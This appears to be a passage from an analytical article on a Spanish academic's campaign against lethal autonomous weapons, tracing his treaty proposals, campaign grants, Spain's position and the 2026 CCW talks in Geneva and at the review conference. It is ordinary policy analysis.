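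The 2021 text is more precise. It calls for a binding treaty, or a new protocol to the CCW, that would prohibit developing, researching and deploying weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Commanders could still use algorithms for support, as long as people made the decisions. An officer who approves targets proposed by a computer would therefore seem to comply, though the chapter also warns of automation bias. It does not specify how much time or information the officer would need for the approval to count as meaningful human control.

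They also leave unclear when control is required. They want it "both" in an earlier phase, through legal and technical protocols that the system cannot ignore, "or" during the process, through physical controls for an operator. If control in the earlier phase is enough, the Harpy would meet their standard, as it would meet the vague one in the 2018 book.

In 2018 the authors attributed the power to set goals only to future machines, which they called LIWS, but in 2021 they made it part of their definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general. They also cite a Future of Life Institute count of 256 autonomous systems and say that all of them have, or can have, human control at some point. A ban based on this definition would therefore leave out existing weapons, as would a treaty against LIWS alone.

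Rodríguez Álvarez and Pere Brunet wrote *Por una prohibición de las armas autónomas: argumentos para un tratado vinculante* ("For a ban on autonomous weapons: arguments for a binding treaty"). The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists it as a 20-page commissioned report dated 22 October 2025, but does not say who commissioned it. From May to November 2025, Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante also led a project under a Stop Killer Robots grants round. The coalition may have paid for the report, but the university does not link the report to the project or list Brunet as a member of the project.

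The university's entry does not describe the treaty's terms either. The title shows that he still wanted a legally binding prohibition rather than a voluntary code of conduct. This is consistent with a two-tier treaty, which would also contain binding prohibitions.

### A full ban, a two-tier treaty or existing law

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it wanted human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and scale. The UN Secretary-General has also called for a binding two-tier treaty, according to a draft resolution the United Nations published in October 2025. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC argues that new rules would also help developers by making the law clearer and sparing them costly redesigns.

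Both the Red Cross and Rodríguez Álvarez would ban a drone that hunts infantry on its own. They differ over weapons such as the Harpy, which attacks radars. The Red Cross approach could allow it in a small area with no civilians nearby and a person able to call it off. The kind of complete ban he demanded in 2022 would prohibit it everywhere. He would also stop research on autonomous weapons, while the Red Cross paper is mostly about their use.

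On the last page of the 2022 article, Rodríguez Álvarez responds to proposals for regulation. The talks had by then been stuck for almost two years, which he blames on the United States, Russia and China. He warns that the deadlock may tempt people to settle for tactical and operational rules on the weapons, which would amount to accepting that they exist. In the 2021 chapter, he and Martínez Quirante object to regulation on more practical grounds. They write that in theory armies should use these weapons only against military targets in unpopulated areas, but that it would be naive to expect that they won't be used in cities.

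The history of landmines supports his warning only in part. In 1996 the CCW states adopted stricter rules on mines, and disappointment with those rules helped bring about a separate treaty a year later that banned anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia and China stayed outside the ban and accepted only the rules, which is roughly the outcome he fears. His objection is strongest against rules on use alone, and he does not explain why a two-tier treaty would accept the weapons it prohibits.

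He has not always been so hostile to rules. In chapter III of the English book, he reproduces without comment a long passage from *The Economist* that recommends human supervision, explainable systems and a code of conduct proposed by France and Germany. The magazine calls this a "realistic and sensible way forward", even though it would not halt autonomous weapons. The passage directly follows his demand for binding guarantees that no machine may take a human life. More recently, the UAB (2026) described ICRAC, to which he belongs, as an advocate of "strong regulation". That may only be a press officer's wording, and it does not show that he has changed his mind.

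Some military powers want neither a ban nor a two-tier treaty. *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (Telos, 2025) lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea among the states that consider existing law sufficient. According to the article, they argue that new prohibitions would hinder innovation and weaken their strategic advantages. Sharkey, however, had counted China among the supporters of a ban in 2018, though only of a ban on use.

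Rodríguez Álvarez answers directly with his legal premise from 2022, that nobody can guarantee compliance or properly review such weapons. In the English book he adds that governments can always escape a legal argument by appealing to national security, so the law needs support from ethics. In 2020 and 2021, he and Martínez Quirante repeat their charge that governments use defence as a subterfuge. That may be true of some governments, but a state that expects its neighbour to build the weapons can sincerely want them for defence.

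In the IDEES article, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez write that fear of a dystopian future is a legitimate reason for a total ban or a moratorium, but that the notion of human dignity and the Martens clause must first be strengthened to defend that position. They come close to their opponents here by admitting that the existing principles are not yet enough to support a ban. The military powers could welcome that admission, but it is also why Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez want a new treaty.

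## Campaigning in Spain and at the UN in Geneva

On 11 March 2019, Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante presented their book at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, a cultural centre in Madrid. ICRAC, the Centre Delàs and three other Spanish peace groups then introduced the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The programme, ICRAC's *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots* (2019), names Rodríguez Álvarez as the contact person and calls for a preventive ban through a treaty and national laws. It warns that once one country deploys fully autonomous weapons, others may feel forced to follow, and that investment and new military doctrine will then make it harder to turn back. In his announcement on ICRAC's website, he linked the event to the electoral cycle. Spain held a general election that April.

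By 2022 Rodríguez Álvarez was the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots in Spain. He writes in his article of that year that the Spanish campaign gave lectures and university classes, produced videos and reports, and kept in contact with political parties. He does not name the parties or say how they responded. He gives much of the credit to other groups, including Amnesty International's Spanish section and Gernika Gogoratuz, a Basque peace research centre. He also calls Stop Killer Robots the first "intersectional" campaign of the peace movement, because it asks which groups of people the weapons would harm most.

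### Four campaign grants

The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists four projects under the coalition's grant rounds.

| Dates | Role of Rodríguez Álvarez | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2021 | Principal investigator | None listed |
| April to September 2022 | Collaborator | Martínez Quirante (principal investigator), Pere Brunet, Tica Font and four others |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Collaborator | Martínez Quirante (principal investigator), Brunet and Font |
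| May to November 2025 | Co-principal investigator | Martínez Quirante (principal investigator) |

The university classes all four as international research projects, although their titles consist only of the campaign's name and the number of the grant round. It gives no amounts or results. Rodríguez Álvarez therefore studies a cause for which his university group has received campaign grants. This is a reason to distinguish his scholarship from his advocacy, which his publications sometimes make difficult. The money does not explain his views, however, since he called for a ban in 2018, three years before the first of these projects.

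The commissioned report he wrote with Brunet in October 2025 appears to be the one that Stop Killer Robots says Spanish campaigners produced with the Centre Delàs to give policymakers arguments for a ban. The coalition's *Annual Report 2025* includes a picture of a Spanish publication with the same title and describes it as support for advocacy. It is best read as an advocate's brief, however good its arguments are.

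### Meetings, motions and a thin record

In 2025 he and Martínez Quirante met the defence minister, Margarita Robles, in his best-documented contact with the Spanish government. According to Stop Killer Robots, they discussed the need for a robust framework to ensure that the armed forces use artificial intelligence responsibly, in line with democratic values and human rights. This is a much milder goal than a ban, and a defence minister can easily agree with it. The coalition does not report any promise from Robles.

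The coalition also says campaigners distributed the new report among parliamentarians and officials, and that this "ensured" its positions became part of policy considerations. It cites no law, motion or vote as evidence, and many reports sent to officials go unread. In the same year, 41 parliamentarians from eight countries signed the coalition's pledge of support, but none were from Spain.

Beyond this, there is little public record of his own work with Spanish institutions. No hearing in the Spanish Congress, motion in the Catalan Parliament or city council vote appears to bear his name. He may well have had unrecorded private conversations, but nobody can measure their effect.

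The Congress has discussed the subject without any visible link to Rodríguez Álvarez. In November 2021 the far-right party Vox proposed a motion on military artificial intelligence that would allow lethal autonomous weapons only under controls strict enough for a person to take over at any moment (records of the Congreso de los Diputados). Vox does not share his anti-militarism, so the idea of human control clearly had some appeal beyond the peace movement. The idea need not have come from Spanish campaigners, however, because the European Parliament had passed a resolution on military artificial intelligence that January. In February 2025 a committee's agenda included a motion from the conservative Partido Popular on promoting artificial intelligence in defence and using it well (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025).

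Other campaigners were approaching politicians. *The Expansion of the Debate on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (Rodriguez and Martins, 2023) describes a plan by the InterAgency Institute, another group working with the coalition, to bring Spanish and Portuguese parliamentarians together. The Centre Delàs runs its own campaigns, and Xarxanet calls Tica Font one of the most authoritative voices on the subject. If Spanish policy changed because of the campaign, Rodríguez Álvarez would deserve only part of the credit.

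### What Spain wants

Spain told the other CCW states in 2018 that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop or acquire them. According to Rodriguez and Martins, it supported opening negotiations and wanted sufficient human control over all weapons, but did not support proposals for a complete ban.

Spain restated its position in May 2024 for the UN Secretary-General's report *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024). It endorsed the guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019 and favoured a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations. It also cited a strategy that its defence ministry approved in July 2023, under which any military use of artificial intelligence must allow clear human supervision so that someone can be held responsible for the result.

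Spain's submission does not say which weapons belong in the prohibited tier. In the same United Nations report, the United States also describes its proposal as two-tier. Its first tier covers weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law, which existing law already forbids. The Red Cross would prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people. Spain's submission is compatible with either version. An officer supervising an attack from a screen might also satisfy the ministry's strategy without having meaningful human control.

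In September 2025 Spain was one of 42 states that declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text, a draft of possible treaty elements that the GGE's chair keeps revising. But Spain has supported the process without being one of its leaders. Stop Killer Robots does not list it among the sponsors of a General Assembly resolution on the weapons that December, and it was not among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in 2026.

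The campaign's influence is hard to find in this history. Spain already favoured negotiations in 2018, before any of the four projects began. France and Germany also signed the September 2025 statement, so no cause particular to Spain is needed to explain its signature. The Spanish government has not adopted Rodríguez Álvarez's position on a complete ban, the issue that matters most to him.

### Geneva in March 2026

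The GGE met in Geneva from 2 to 6 March 2026, with its mandate due to end that year. Rodríguez Álvarez attended for ICRAC as an accredited academic observer, with Abdulkarim Baybah, a doctoral student. He helped prepare and argue for ICRAC's proposals, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026). Observers can try to persuade delegations but have no part in the consensus itself.

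ICRAC demanded, at a minimum, that states accept positive obligations to ensure meaningful human judgement, prohibit systems that cannot guarantee adequate human control, and require transparency, oversight and accountability. Positive obligations require states to act, for example by giving an operator enough information to assess a target, and not just to refrain from certain acts.

These demands are more modest than the ones Rodríguez Álvarez made under his own name in 2022. They do not mention research or rule out autonomous weapons that people can adequately control. In 2022 he warned against settling for rules on how armies use the weapons, but in Geneva he helped promote a text that combined a prohibition with rules. ICRAC called the demands a minimum, so he did not have to abandon his larger aim, and campaigners who want to influence a draft have to work with its contents. Stop Killer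 Robots likewise now describes its goal as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

Sharkey's objection to "appropriate" judgement in the 2012 American policy also applies to "meaningful" judgement and "adequate" control. The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, it argued that a focus on control obscures the real difficulty of making sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It also expected autonomous functions to be more appropriate than manual control in a growing number of situations. On this view, a weapon that reliably does what its commander intended is acceptable even if nobody watches the final attack.

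In his own contribution, Rodríguez Álvarez stressed that governing military artificial intelligence is also a matter of democratic values, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. He wants a framework that is transparent, participatory and open to audit, because automating critical functions may change the balance between institutions, citizens and the armed forces. The university's summary does not explain how the balance would change, but one possible example is a president who orders troops to fire on protesters. The order fails if enough soldiers refuse, whereas a president with autonomous weapons would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

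This argument is unusual in a debate dominated by the rules of war, and it would hold even if the machines identified targets perfectly. But the CCW is a poor place to act on it, because the convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, and not riots or other internal disturbances. A new protocol with the same scope would not stop the president in this example from using the weapons against a demonstration.

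### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every few years, and the one in November 2026 had to decide what would follow the GGE's mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. In March, the UAB's law faculty warned that states would find it hard to meet the UN's timetable. In August, the ICRC argued that the rolling text was a solid basis for a binding treaty.

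Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW had 128 parties, so that support would probably have won a majority vote, but the convention does not hold such votes.

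In *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Stanciuc (2026) draws on Politico and NPR reports to describe how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations talked informally instead, but they still needed Russia's consent to adopt anything. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

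Even states that favoured an agreement differed on how binding it should be. France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both, like Spain, had signed the September 2025 statement, which referred to negotiating an "instrument", a word that can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Leaving the question of legal force for later had allowed 42 governments to agree on the statement.

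The conference ended at about half past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under humanitarian law, and government experts are due to report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. According to Stanciuc, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared going home with nothing. Consensus usually favours the states that want least. Russia could accept a failed conference more easily than Austria could, so Austria had more reason to give way.

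Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. The result is a small advance, because the GGE's previous mandate was to formulate "elements" of an instrument and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. But both mandates left the instrument's legal nature open, so after three years of work the states had made no progress on the question that divided them most.

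Rodríguez Álvarez does not appear to have published a reaction in the two weeks after the conference. In 2022 he had blamed the deadlock on the United States, Russia and China. The United States and Russia again did much to prevent a stronger result, but the EU diplomats also named several democracies allied with the United States, and did not name China. Opposition to binding rules was therefore wider than he had suggested.

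### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want binding rules could stop waiting for consensus and negotiate outside the CCW. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines this way, and those that joined adopted a treaty in Oslo less than a year later. States could also go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and in 2016 set up the negotiations that produced the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

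In December 2025, 164 countries voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, but that does not establish a majority for the second route. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could vote for it without wanting to leave the CCW.

Governments disagreed about the choice of forum well before the conference. Egypt told the United Nations in 2024 that the GGE had made minimal progress because some states wrongly believed they could keep absolute dominance in this field. It praised the General Assembly for giving every country an equal chance to take part. Russia said that moving the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive, and it regards the GGE as the place to balance humanitarian concerns against states' interest in legitimate self-defence. The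 United States warned that efforts that excluded interested states or did not work by consensus could lead to fragmentation and conflicting approaches. Both countries have an obvious interest in a forum where they hold a veto, but the American warning may still be right.

The main objection to an outside treaty is that the leading military powers might not join. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. If the same happened here, the treaty would mostly bind countries such as Spain, which said in 2018 that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and wanted none. It would also do little to reduce the danger of escalation that Rodríguez Álvarez described in 2022, since two hostile states that had refused to sign could still send out autonomous submarines.

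Supporters of the outside route can answer that a treaty may influence countries that never sign it. The United States stayed out of the mine ban but hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards, though in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia.

Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons. Journalists and doctors can find a mine where it has injured people, and can identify it by its design. A drone that selected its own target can look exactly like one that a pilot controlled, and the difference may lie in software that only the army can inspect. A government outside the treaty could deny having used the autonomous mode.

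In 2021 Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante were willing to accept either a separate treaty or a new CCW protocol, and his 2022 article still described the CCW as a body that could create the ban. A treaty among willing states would have a better chance of including the strict prohibition he wants, because no opponent could veto it. His campaign would then have to persuade the Spanish government to join. Spain is a party to the bans on mines and cluster munitions, but it has not joined the ban on nuclear weapons, which NATO opposes.
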